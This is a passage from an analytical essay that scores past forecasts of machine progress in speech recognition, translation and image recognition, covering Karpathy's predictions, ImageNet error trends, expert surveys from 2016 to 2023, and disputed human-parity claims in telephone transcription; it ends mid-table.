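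The predictions for 2019 did worse overall. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements and again asked volunteers to judge them. According to a reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 24 percent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 65 percent were "false" or "weakly false". Speech may have been one of the better areas this time. Another reader, who had skimmed the list, thought Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but that several predictions about speech recognition, captions and translation had come true "within the last few years".

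Rating a prediction true or false for a particular year treats an error of five years like an error of fifty. Kurzweil objected to this, citing his bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. If a machine passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but would have been much closer than critics who expected it to take centuries. If Skype Translator counts as a translating telephone, that prediction supports his complaint, because his date was wrong but closer than the professionals' median. His prediction about dictated text does not support it, because seventeen years after his date there is still no sign that he was only a few years early.

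## Expectations for image recognition before and after 2012

Vision researchers seem to have had no equivalent of the repeated ASRU surveys, so we have to infer their expectations from individual remarks, a bet, a webcomic and the scores in an annual contest. This evidence is weaker than a survey because people remember and repeat the forecasts that turned out to be strikingly wrong. But some of the forecasters explained their reasoning at length, which the speech researchers had no room to do in a survey that asked for dates.

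### HAL's eyesight in 1997

In 1997 MIT Press published *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of essays comparing real technology with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*. To mark its publication, Garfinkel (1997) went through HAL's abilities one by one in *2001 Double Take*, an article for Wired magazine. He wrote that computers should match HAL's speech recognition by 2001 and that natural-sounding synthetic speech was about five years away, but he gave no date for general vision.

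Laboratories could already track people around a room, and programs could pick out a face from a few hundred full-frontal photographs with about 90 percent accuracy. But each program did only one job. Takeo Kanade, director of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, said, "We can recognize a particular helmet, but not 'helmet' in general." Garfinkel thought general vision would need common sense, which nobody knew how to program. Bar-Hillel had said much the same about translation in 1960.

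The closest Garfinkel's article comes to a dated forecast about vision is its prediction that computers would be able to get the gist of a conversation from the speaker's face within ten years. The prediction can't be scored because "gist" is too vague. Arthur C. Clarke, who created the story of *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick, believed that computers would never be able to read lips.

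### A ceiling and a photograph

Andrej Karpathy (2011), in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, made a more precise forecast about CIFAR-10, a test in which a program sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as birds and cats. In 2011 the best program was right about 80 percent of the time. Karpathy, who later worked in the Stanford laboratory that organised the ImageNet contest, sorted 400 of the images by hand and got about 94 percent right. He predicted that it would be "hard to go above 80%", though programs might reach 85 to 90 percent. He reasoned that 50,000 training images were too few to show birds and dogs in every pose and from every angle.

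The best neural networks reached about 92 percent by September 2014 and 95 percent by 2015, when Karpathy added a note calling his prediction "way off". The training set had not grown, so the newer methods must have learned more from the same pictures than he had thought possible.

Karpathy's best-known forecast is about a single photograph. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, identifies it as an August 2010 picture of Barack Obama jokingly putting his toe on a scale while an aide weighs himself. According to Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, a viewer who finds it funny has to work out that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, that Obama's foot raises the reading, that the aide cannot see this, that people tend to be self-conscious about their weight, and that the onlookers are laughing at the confusion the aide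 is about to feel.

Vision systems at the time labeled whole images or drew boxes around objects. On 22 October 2012, Karpathy wrote of the gap between computer vision and human understanding, "We are very, very far and this depresses me." He had heard the argument that more images, video and text, together with a clever learning algorithm, would be enough to close the gap, but he doubted it and suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

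Karpathy named neither a year nor a test, so there is no agreed date on which machines met his standard. A system might describe the foot on the scale without explaining the joke. It might also explain the joke only because it had learned from Karpathy's own explanation, online since 2012, so a fair test would need a new photograph. By 2024 programmers had ready access to language models that accept images. If such a model can explain an equally difficult new photograph, "very, very far" meant roughly a decade. Karpathy was more clearly wrong about how machines would learn to do this, since these models have no bodies and learned from enormous collections of text and images.

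### Extrapolating the ImageNet scores

From 2010, the ImageNet contest tested roughly Kanade's problem of recognising a kind of object, whatever its colour or shape. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers measured the program's top-5 error on 100,000 more, whose labels they kept secret. The scores up to 2014 in the table come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the result from February 2015, and the last two are from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

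| Date | System | Best top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Microsoft, outside the contest | 4.94% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Between 2010 and 2011, the error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, leaving it 20.7 points above the 5.1 percent that Karpathy achieved himself in 2014. Nobody in 2011 could have used his figure as a target, but extrapolating to it shows what the early scores implied. At 2.4 points a year, a machine would have reached 5.1 percent in 8.6 years, or about 2020. Error rates often fall by a constant proportion instead, because the last mistakes are the hardest to remove. The 2011 error was 0.915 times the 2010 error, and at that yearly ratio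 it would have taken about 18 years to reach 5.1 percent, in 2029. Microsoft passed the mark in early 2015, so the two forecasts would have been about five and fourteen years too late.

A trend drawn through two points depends heavily on luck. If the 2011 winner had scored 27 percent instead of 25.8, the straight line would also have pointed to 2029.

A third year of data on the same methods would have made the forecast worse. In 2012 the best entry apart from Toronto's had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly above the previous year's winner. The best-fitting straight line through 28.2, 25.8 and 26.2 reaches 5.1 percent in about 2033. The older methods had stalled, and the scores up to 2011 contained no information about deep neural networks, which replaced those methods. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network for Toronto in 2012, and almost every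 team in the 2013 contest used one.

The same arithmetic works well after the change. Between 2012 and 2013 the error fell from 16.4 to 11.7 percent. A straight line through those two scores reaches 5.1 percent in 2014, and a constant ratio reaches it in 2015. But the straight line reaches zero about a year after it reaches 5.1 percent, so its forecasts would soon have been wrong.

Extrapolation is a reasonable way to predict what a method will do next, as long as the method still has room to improve. A forecaster in 2011 could not have known that a better method would win the following year, but methods do get replaced, so the forecaster could have put some probability on dates much earlier than the trend implied. Speech researchers had just learned the same lesson from Microsoft's neural networks in August 2011.

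### Which human a machine has to beat

The 5.1 percent error rate is one person's score, and Karpathy (2014) describes how he got it in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. His laboratory considered hiring people online, then paying undergraduates, and then held a labelling party for its own experts. Even with the list cut to about 100 categories, people still made errors on 13 to 15 percent of the images. Karpathy then practised on 500 images and labelled 1,500 more himself, at about one a minute. He had to tell apart some of the more than 120 dog breeds among the categories.

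The date of human parity is much earlier if the standard is a less diligent person. AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI, tested five people without special training on the task. Their median error rate was 19 percent, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Human standard | Top-5 error | Machines were below it by |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
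| A second expert, with less practice than Karpathy | about 12% | 2013 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | February 2015 |
| Karpathy's guess for a team of dedicated experts | 3% | 2017 |

In February 2015, image recognition only barely beat the human error rate of 5.1 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues reached 4.94 percent by combining six neural networks, and their best single network had an error of 5.71 percent. The difference between 4.94 and 5.1 percent is two or three images in Karpathy's sample of 1,500, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps for this reason, *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, which had a clearer margin, as the first system to beat people.

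Karpathy wrote in September 2014 that people would "soon" outperform the best systems only with significant effort, expertise and time. Within six months, several systems had beaten him. His forecast was right, but he was "astonished to see such rapid progress" and had evidently expected it to take longer.

### A research team and five years

On 24 September 2014, about three weeks after Karpathy's post, the webcomic xkcd published *Tasks*, a strip in which a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photo was taken in a national park. She says this will take a few hours. He also wants it to check whether the photo is of a bird, and she replies, "I'll need a research team and five years." The caption is about the difference between the easy and "the virtually impossible".

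The hidden text of the xkcd strip describes an earlier forecast. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky of MIT supposedly expected a couple of undergraduates to get a computer to identify the objects in a scene by the end of the summer. Half a century later, according to the text, people were "still working on it". The story probably comes from the Summer Vision Project, which Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert proposed in 1966.

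Taken literally, the programmer's estimate points to 2019. The photo-sharing site Flickr responded with a working website called PARK or BIRD. Flickr's *Introducing* explains that the company "already had the technology in place", because its vision team had been working for about a year on recognising more than 1,000 things. According to *1425*, the page on the strip at the fan site explain xkcd, Flickr said the bird part took "less than 5 years to build" and could still be improved.

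The joke was therefore out of date when it appeared, if an imperfect bird detector counts. Its estimate of the effort was more accurate, since Flickr did need a research team, which could build on years of other people's work. The estimate soon became too high for everyone else. On the strip's tenth anniversary, Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called the bird check "trivially easy" and listed several ready-made tools for it.

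The cartoonist's view was not unusually out of date. For *Helping robots see the big picture*, published in *Science* that October, Bohannon (2014) asked the AI researcher D. Scott Phoenix about the state of the art in machine vision. Phoenix ironically recommended a video in which a robot making a sandwich drops a slice of bread on the toaster and the bread bounces off.

### A bet for one gelato

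Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, two vision researchers at Berkeley, made a bet with much clearer terms. It concerned R-CNN, a system Malik had helped develop for finding objects in a photograph and drawing a box around each. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, passes each through a neural network and classifies the result. *Rich Feature Hierarchies* (Girshick, 2014) reports that it scored 53.7 percent on PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard test of this task, compared with 33.4 percent for a popular earlier method.

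R-CNN owed much of its success to the labelled photographs in ImageNet, which its network trained on before it trained on PASCAL VOC's own images. Efros hoped that a network could learn as much from unlabelled pictures. Under the terms quoted in lecture slides from Georgia Tech, Malik would buy Efros one gelato if, by 23 September 2015, some method matched or beat R-CNN on PASCAL VOC "without the use of any extra, human annotations".

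Efros worked on one attempt himself. *Unsupervised Visual Representation* (Doersch, 2015) describes a network that first learns from unlabelled photographs by predicting how their parts fit together. When used in R-CNN, this network outperformed every other method that used only the labels supplied with PASCAL, but it did not match a network trained on ImageNet, so Efros's date was too early. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Goyal, 2019) mentions the bet and calls the hope behind it still "unfulfilled".

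That hope was harder to meet than the bet, because Goyal was writing about learning without labels outperforming learning with labels, and the labelled methods kept improving. The bet only required a method to match R-CNN's fixed score, so somebody may have met its terms before 2019. Either way, a leading researcher expected progress too soon, in the same years when others in his field expected it too late.

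### Where the winning systems failed

When Kaiming He and colleagues announced a system that beat the estimated human error rate of 5.1 percent on ImageNet, they warned that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. Machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognize easily. The system correctly classified every test image in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but its error rate was 49 percent for letter openers and 38 percent for spotlights.

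Karpathy had compared his own mistakes with GoogLeNet's on the same 1,500 images. GoogLeNet made about 102 errors. In 22, the object was small or thin, such as an ant on a stem. In 13, the photographer had applied a filter that distorted the colours or contrast, and in about 6 the object was a drawing, a statue, a toy or another abstract form. He attributed none of his own errors to these causes. He also found that people coped better than GoogLeNet with unusual viewpoints, such as a rotated image, though he gave no separate count.

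Most of Karpathy's roughly 77 errors had different causes. He confused similar breeds or species in 28 cases, and in 18 he did not realise that the right category was on the list. Without these 46 errors, his error rate would fall to about 2 percent. GoogLeNet's rate would fall to about 4 percent without its 41 errors on small, filtered and abstract images, which would have beaten Karpathy's actual score in 2014. The result of the headline comparison therefore depended on how many images the test happened to contain of the kinds each tended to get wrong.

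A system's error rate will be higher than the test suggests if a user's photographs include far more of the conditions it handles badly. Some difficult objects may not be in the test at all. In *Tutorial*, from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), a lecturer explains that standard datasets leave out objects such as crumpled shirts because they are too hard.

In August 2016, after the press had begun to describe machine vision as superhuman, Piekniewski (2016), in *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, ran an ImageNet-trained version of ResNet on videos he had shot in the street and in the corridors near his office. He concluded that vision was "NOT a solved problem" and that researchers were "barely scratching the surface". Without error rates for the videos, his demonstration does not show how much accuracy the network lost outside the contest. Karpathy's counts are more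 precise, but they describe one network from 2014, and he expected later systems to handle filters and rotated images fairly easily.

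## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

In the spring of 2016, machine learning researchers estimated when computers would be able to do 32 tasks, and with what probability. Eight of the tasks involve speech, translation or images. The survey described each task in some detail and asked how likely it was, so the answers are easier to score than the remarks and bets about vision, or the years without probabilities that speech researchers wrote on Moore's sheet.

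*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21 percent) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to take part.

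Each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones, and each milestone received answers from at least 24 people. A specialist in robotics might therefore have predicted when the transcription milestone would be reached, something that never happened in the ASRU surveys.

Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year if it wanted to. These are forecasts of capability, and a task can become feasible without anyone building the system, so the lack of a demonstration does not prove a forecast wrong.

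### Two versions of the question

Each respondent received one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to both. The last column below combines the two versions.

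| Task | Years until a 10, 50 and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Combined median, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical person | 5, 10, 20 | 65% | 7.8 |
| Read text aloud so that an expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | 9 |
| Translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, as well as an untrained bilingual | 3, 7, 15 | 50% | 8 |
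| Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 5, 10, 15 | 30% | 10 |
| Translate a newly discovered language, using one bilingual document, as well as a team of experts | 10, 20, 50 | 20% | 16.6 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 50% | about 7 |
| Recognise an object in real scenes after seeing one labelled image of it | 4.5, 8, 20 | 25% | 9.4 |
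| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from a very different angle | 5, 10, 20 | 50% | 11.6 |

AI Impacts found that researchers usually gave later forecasts when asked how likely a task was to be feasible within a fixed number of years than when asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. For recognising an object from one image, those asked for a number of years gave eight years for an even chance, which implies more than a 50 percent chance within ten. Those asked about fixed periods gave only a 25 percent chance within ten years. Transcription is an exception, with a median chance of 65 percent within ten years.

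The survey team did not know which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time, then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. For transcription, this gives 7.8 years, or early 2024. The median for the fixed-probabilities version is ten years, or mid-2026. A machine that reached the milestone in 2025 would be later than the first forecast but earlier than the second.

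The forecast dates also depend on how the answers are averaged. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 answers in two ways. When they averaged the curves, as in the original paper, they found an even chance of grouping unfamiliar images by late 2023. They also described each person's curve by two numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and took the median of each. This second method, which is less sensitive to extreme answers, gave a date of late 2034. For transcription, the two methods gave 2024.3 and 2026.6.

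In the data that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed, the ten-year median for transcription comes from 17 people and the 4.5-year median for grouping images from ten. Samples this small are enough to distinguish a forecast of seven years from one of thirty, but not from one of nine.

### Scoring all 32 milestones

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 15. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but the definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to build a system. He therefore compared what had been publicly achieved with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half years, which he estimated at about nine milestones.

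To calculate a Brier score, Levermore used the fixed-probabilities medians and rounded down to the last probability reached. If respondents gave a milestone a 10 percent chance by year five and a 50 percent chance by year ten, he used 10 percent for any date between the two. He rounded anything below 10 percent up to 10. The average score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent for every milestone would score.

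By comparison, a forecaster who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which ones, would have given each a 28 percent chance and scored 0.22. The researchers' views about which tasks would come first therefore added very little. They still had some value, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones.

He also tested whether the forecasts were too early or too late overall. Multiplying the respondents' times by 1.5 would have changed their score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and dividing them by 1.5 would have changed it to 0.29. Both changes made the forecasts worse, so he concluded that the respondents were "in general pretty accurate".

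His rounding makes this test somewhat unfair to earlier dates. Six of the ten milestones he judged met had a median of ten years. Dividing ten by 1.5 gives 6.7 years, which is still later than his cutoff of 5.5, so all six still count as 10 percent forecasts and the earlier dates don't improve their scores. Drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities, instead of rounding, removes most of this problem. The scores are then about 0.23 for the later dates, 0.22 for the actual ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The actual forecasts still do best, but the differences are too small to rule out a modest bias either way.

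In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared the experts' median dates with his own estimates of when machines reached each milestone. He found that the experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, a balance he called "just right". Only one miss fell outside their 90 percent range. They had been 90 percent sure that a machine would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and none had.

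These tallies depend on who judges the milestones. Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones from the 2016 survey as achieved by January 2022, when its respondents would have expected about four. One was poker, where Pluribus, a program by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, had beaten top players. The other was outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, which they credited to DeepMind's Agent57. Levermore and Alexander, judging more than a year after that date, both accepted poker but rejected Atari.

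### Two verdicts that change the score

We can apply the same method to the eight speech, translation and image milestones alone. The table shows each milestone's rounded probability after five and a half years and its verdict from February 2023.

| Task | Forecast | Verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group unfamiliar images | 50% | Met | 0.25 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10% | Met | 0.81 |
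| Make a video from a new angle | 10% | Met | 0.81 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |
| Learn to translate from subtitled films | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |
| Recognise an object from one image | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |

The probabilities add up to 1.2, so respondents expected machines to have reached about one of these milestones, but machines had reached three. The squared errors add up to 1.92, which gives a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50 percent. On these figures, the researchers expected progress to come later than it did.

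Transcription and new-angle video account for 1.62 of the total squared error of 1.92. If neither had been met, each would have contributed only 0.01, and the Brier score would be 0.04. Machines would then have reached one milestone when respondents expected 1.2, which shows no sign of bias. If only one of the two had been met, the score would be 0.14. Drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities instead of rounding makes little difference. The expected number rises to 1.9, and the score is 0.22 with both milestones met and 0.04 with neither.

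Both verdicts are open to dispute. In his first table, Alexander dates new-angle video to 2021 and transcription to 2022, but in two later tables in the same essay he marks both as not yet achieved, without explaining the change. He counts six milestones that the experts dated too late and six that they dated too early. Under the later verdicts, the number dated too late would fall to four. Levermore's overall count would fall from ten to eight, just below the nine expected, and his Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.16.

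Even if machines had reached three of the eight milestones, this would be only modest evidence that the forecasts were biased. If the rounded probabilities were right and the milestones were independent, machines would reach three or more about 9 percent of the time. The milestones are not independent, because one advance in neural networks can help with several of them, so a cluster of early arrivals is more likely than that even when the forecasts are sound.

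A score of 0.04 would also not prove that the researchers had great foresight. For seven of the eight milestones, the year by which they gave an even chance of success came after the cutoff. Four of the eight had a median of ten years, which put the date in mid-2026. A check in 2023 can therefore show that a milestone arrived much earlier than expected, but it is a weak test of the median dates.

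### Asking again

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked again about 18 of the milestones, five of which are among the eight. They surveyed authors from the same two conferences but changed "feasible" to "achieved and made public", which is easier to judge and harder for a machine to satisfy. In the summer of 2022, Grace's team reran the survey with the original wording and received 738 responses. The table gives the median number of years until each milestone has an even chance of being met, with the calendar year in brackets. All the figures come from the fixed-probabilities version of the question.

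| Task | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 (2026) | 5 (2024) | 5 (2027) |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 (2026) | 3 (2022) | 5 (2027) |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 7 (2023) | 5 (2024) | 5 (2027) |
| Learn to translate from subtitled films | 10 (2026) | not asked | 6 (2028) |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 20 (2036) | not asked | 10 (2032) |
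| Group unfamiliar images | 4.5 (2020) | 5 (2024) | 3 (2025) |
| Recognise an object from one image | 8 (2024) | 10 (2029) | 5 (2027) |
| Make a video from a new angle | 10 (2026) | not asked | 5 (2027) |

It is unclear whether researchers became more optimistic about transcription between 2016 and 2019. The date in the table moves two years earlier. When Zhang and colleagues combined both versions of the question using medians, the date also moved earlier, from 2026.6 to 2024.9. But when they averaged the curves, the date moved later, from 2024.3 to 2025.0. The change in wording could explain this small shift, because a laboratory may take time to build and publish a system that is already feasible.

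Respondents in 2022 gave future dates for some milestones that, by Alexander's verdicts, had already been met. Alexander judged that machines could group unfamiliar images by 2021, but a year later the median respondent expected that task to take another three years. In the most striking case, respondents expected the poker milestone in 2027, although Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019 and all three judges Alexander cites agreed that this met the milestone. By his count, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early.

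Some respondents may have assumed that the survey would not ask about tasks machines could already do, so when a task seemed already solved, they thought they had misunderstood it. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that, according to the judges, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had achieved these tasks when the researchers answered, so the explanation does not apply to them, but the median forecasts were still between four and ten years. He also found that the order in which respondents expected tasks to be achieved had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which machines achieved them.

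Respondents may also have had a stricter standard than the judges. The speech specialists evidently did, since they kept predicting translating telephones after Skype Translator launched. A stricter standard could explain the late date for grouping images, where the wording leaves room for disagreement about how accurate a system must be, but it is a less convincing explanation for poker.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a much larger survey from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Each task received around 250 estimates, several times as many as in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). ChatGPT had appeared since the previous survey, but the predicted dates changed by only one year on average, moving earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for the other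 11. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks on the new list at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

Compared with 2016, however, most of the dates had moved later, despite seven years of rapid progress. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found later dates for 15 of them.

### A similar distance whenever asked

Alexander suggests that many people choose a number of years that sounds right rather than working out a date. An answer of around six years, for example, conveys that a task is hard but that researchers are making progress on it, whether the answer is given in 2016 or 2022. If machines then do the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents look wise and the 2022 respondents look foolish, though both gave the same answer. Moore had noticed a similar habit among speech researchers.

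Between 2016 and 2022, each date would have moved six years later if everyone answered this way, and not at all if everyone had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift across the 32 milestones was three years, so Alexander places the respondents about halfway between these two cases.

The explanation works less well for speech, translation and images. The median shift for the eight milestones was only a year and a half. The dates for transcription, new-angle video and reading aloud each moved from 2026 to 2027, and the date for translating a newly discovered language moved four years earlier. Only the dates for translating like a bilingual and grouping images moved later by four years or more. In most of these cases, respondents in 2022 put the milestone fewer years away than earlier respondents had, as expected if the original date still seemed about right.

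These answers may still reflect a habit of choosing round numbers. In 2016 the median was exactly ten years for four of the eight tasks, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for five of them. People who feel that a task has come closer may just switch from ten years to five. The resulting dates would look steady from one survey to the next even if nobody had estimated them carefully.

Different people answered each time, which makes any shift harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2019 by also questioning some of the original respondents again. Ten of them had dated bilingual-level translation in 2016. Just over three years later, their combined date had moved from 2023 or 2024 to 2029, so the milestone was further away than when they had first answered. The combined date from the six who had dated transcription moved by less than a year. With groups this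 small, one person's changed answer can shift the result considerably, and the stricter wording would have made the later forecasts slightly later. But the difference between the two shifts is too large for the wording alone to explain, and it does not fit a habit of always naming the same number of years ahead.

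## Transcribing accented speech in noise

One of the two disputed verdicts on the 2016 survey concerns transcription. The milestone required a machine to transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" and do it "as well as a typical human can". Respondents gave this an even chance of being feasible by either early 2024 or mid-2026, depending on how one combines their answers.

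The date of success depends on which conditions are included. Without the accents and the noise, machines had arguably reached the milestone before the survey opened. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues note in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that recognisers had already matched or beaten people at transcribing carefully read newspaper speech. Noise did not prevent this either when the vocabulary was small and the task rigidly constrained, and one IBM system for such a task dates from 2006. The hard part is handling unconstrained speech, unfamiliar accents and noise together.

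The phrase "typical human" in the task description matters just as much. Grace and colleagues made the standard less clear by writing in the caption to their chart of forecasts that every milestone means matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". The task description should take precedence over the caption, but its standard is awkward to apply because researchers usually compare machines with professional transcribers. The description also doesn't specify a language or how loud the noise should be.

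### Two human scores for the same telephone calls

In October 2016, about four months after the survey closed, Microsoft claimed human parity in transcribing recorded telephone calls from two collections: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. A few months later, IBM measured human performance on the same calls and got a different result.

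| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, October 2016 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| IBM's best transcriber, March 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft used a commercial firm to transcribe recordings every week, and one week it included the test calls without saying so. One person transcribed each segment from scratch and another corrected the result. The people and the machine heard the same short fragments from one side of a call, so neither could use the other speaker's words as context. On Switchboard, the machine made about a dozen fewer errors than the people, out of more than 1,200. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) found no statistically significant difference between the two.

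MIT Technology Review (2016) wrote that Microsoft "may have moved the goalposts". Researchers had usually cited a human error rate of 4 percent on such calls, which would have put the machine well behind humans. But that figure came from a "personal communication" with no published data, so Microsoft had good reason to measure the rate again.

IBM thought a human error rate of 5.9 percent was high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) describe a much more careful procedure. Three transcribers with good records worked independently, and a fourth checked their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. Unlike Microsoft's transcribers, IBM's could listen to the whole conversation. IBM then reported the score of the transcriber who made the fewest errors, which lowers the human figure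 a little further.

On CallHome, most of the difference between Microsoft's transcribers and IBM's best transcriber came from omissions. Microsoft's transcribers left out 6.5 percent of the words, including "I" 73 times, while IBM's best left out "I" 20 times. People transcribing dozens of hours of recordings probably skip words they are unsure of.

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, so a machine could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's system did make more errors on the four new speakers (7.5 percent) than on the others (5.9 percent). But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap (7.7 against 6.0 percent), so those four people were apparently harder to understand.

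In August 2017 Microsoft announced that its system had reached an error rate of 5.1 percent, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's speech recognition engine is as good as a person*. That was IBM's figure for human transcribers on Switchboard, not on the harder CallHome calls. Stolcke and Droppo called human accuracy a "moving target", because IBM could have lowered its figure again by hiring more transcribers or letting them confer.

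The 2016 milestone avoids this problem because it uses a typical human as its standard. Such a person has no team of checkers and would probably have done worse than either group of professionals. In an earlier study of similar calls, transcribers working quickly disagreed on 9.6 percent of words. The best machines had reached an error rate of 8.0 percent on Switchboard before Microsoft's claim. Machines may therefore have matched a typical person on clear telephone calls before October 2016.

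But the Switchboard calls do not meet the milestone's other conditions. Microsoft's *Human Parity in Speech Recognition* describes Switchboard as "high signal-to-noise speech between strangers", meaning there was little noise. The paper lists meetings, noisy places and distant microphones as harder problems still to come.

### Speakers whom the machines misheard

The strongest evidence about accents from the following years comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large when members of both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain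 it. The researchers traced it to the part of each system that models the sounds of speech.

An average error rate can obscure how bad the worst transcripts are. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20 percent of the roughly 15-second samples from Black speakers, compared with under 2 percent of samples from white speakers.

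Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, collected similar results for other groups. Cloud services had error rates of 32 to 59 percent on non-native speakers. The rate was 78 to 89 percent for people with speech disorders, and 14 to 18 percent even for podcasts by native speakers. He concluded that the claims of 2016 were still an "uncashed check" for many users. He suggested that readers test this informally by joining a video call with several non-native speakers, turning on live captions and comparing the captions with what they understand themselves.

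These error rates make it very hard to argue that the products on sale in 2020 met the milestone, but they are weaker evidence about what a leading laboratory could have built. There is also no score for a typical listener to compare them with, and that listener may struggle with an unfamiliar accent too. "Typical" could refer to the whole country or to the people the speaker usually talks to, who would presumably find the accent easy. Still, it is hard to believe that most Americans would miss half the words in a fifth of those interview samples.

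### Whisper and the professionals

OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, did much better on varied recordings. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, which covered many speakers, microphones and places (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

Radford and colleagues argued that earlier claims of human parity had compared two different abilities. Researchers usually trained a system on part of a collection of recordings and tested it on the rest, so its score reflected how well it handled familiar conditions. The people in the comparison had no such training, so their score reflected how well they handled unfamiliar conditions. To make the comparison fairer, Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on collections it had not trained on. They compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a Meta system trained on LibriSpeech,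 which consists of recordings of people reading books aloud.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean LibriSpeech readings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
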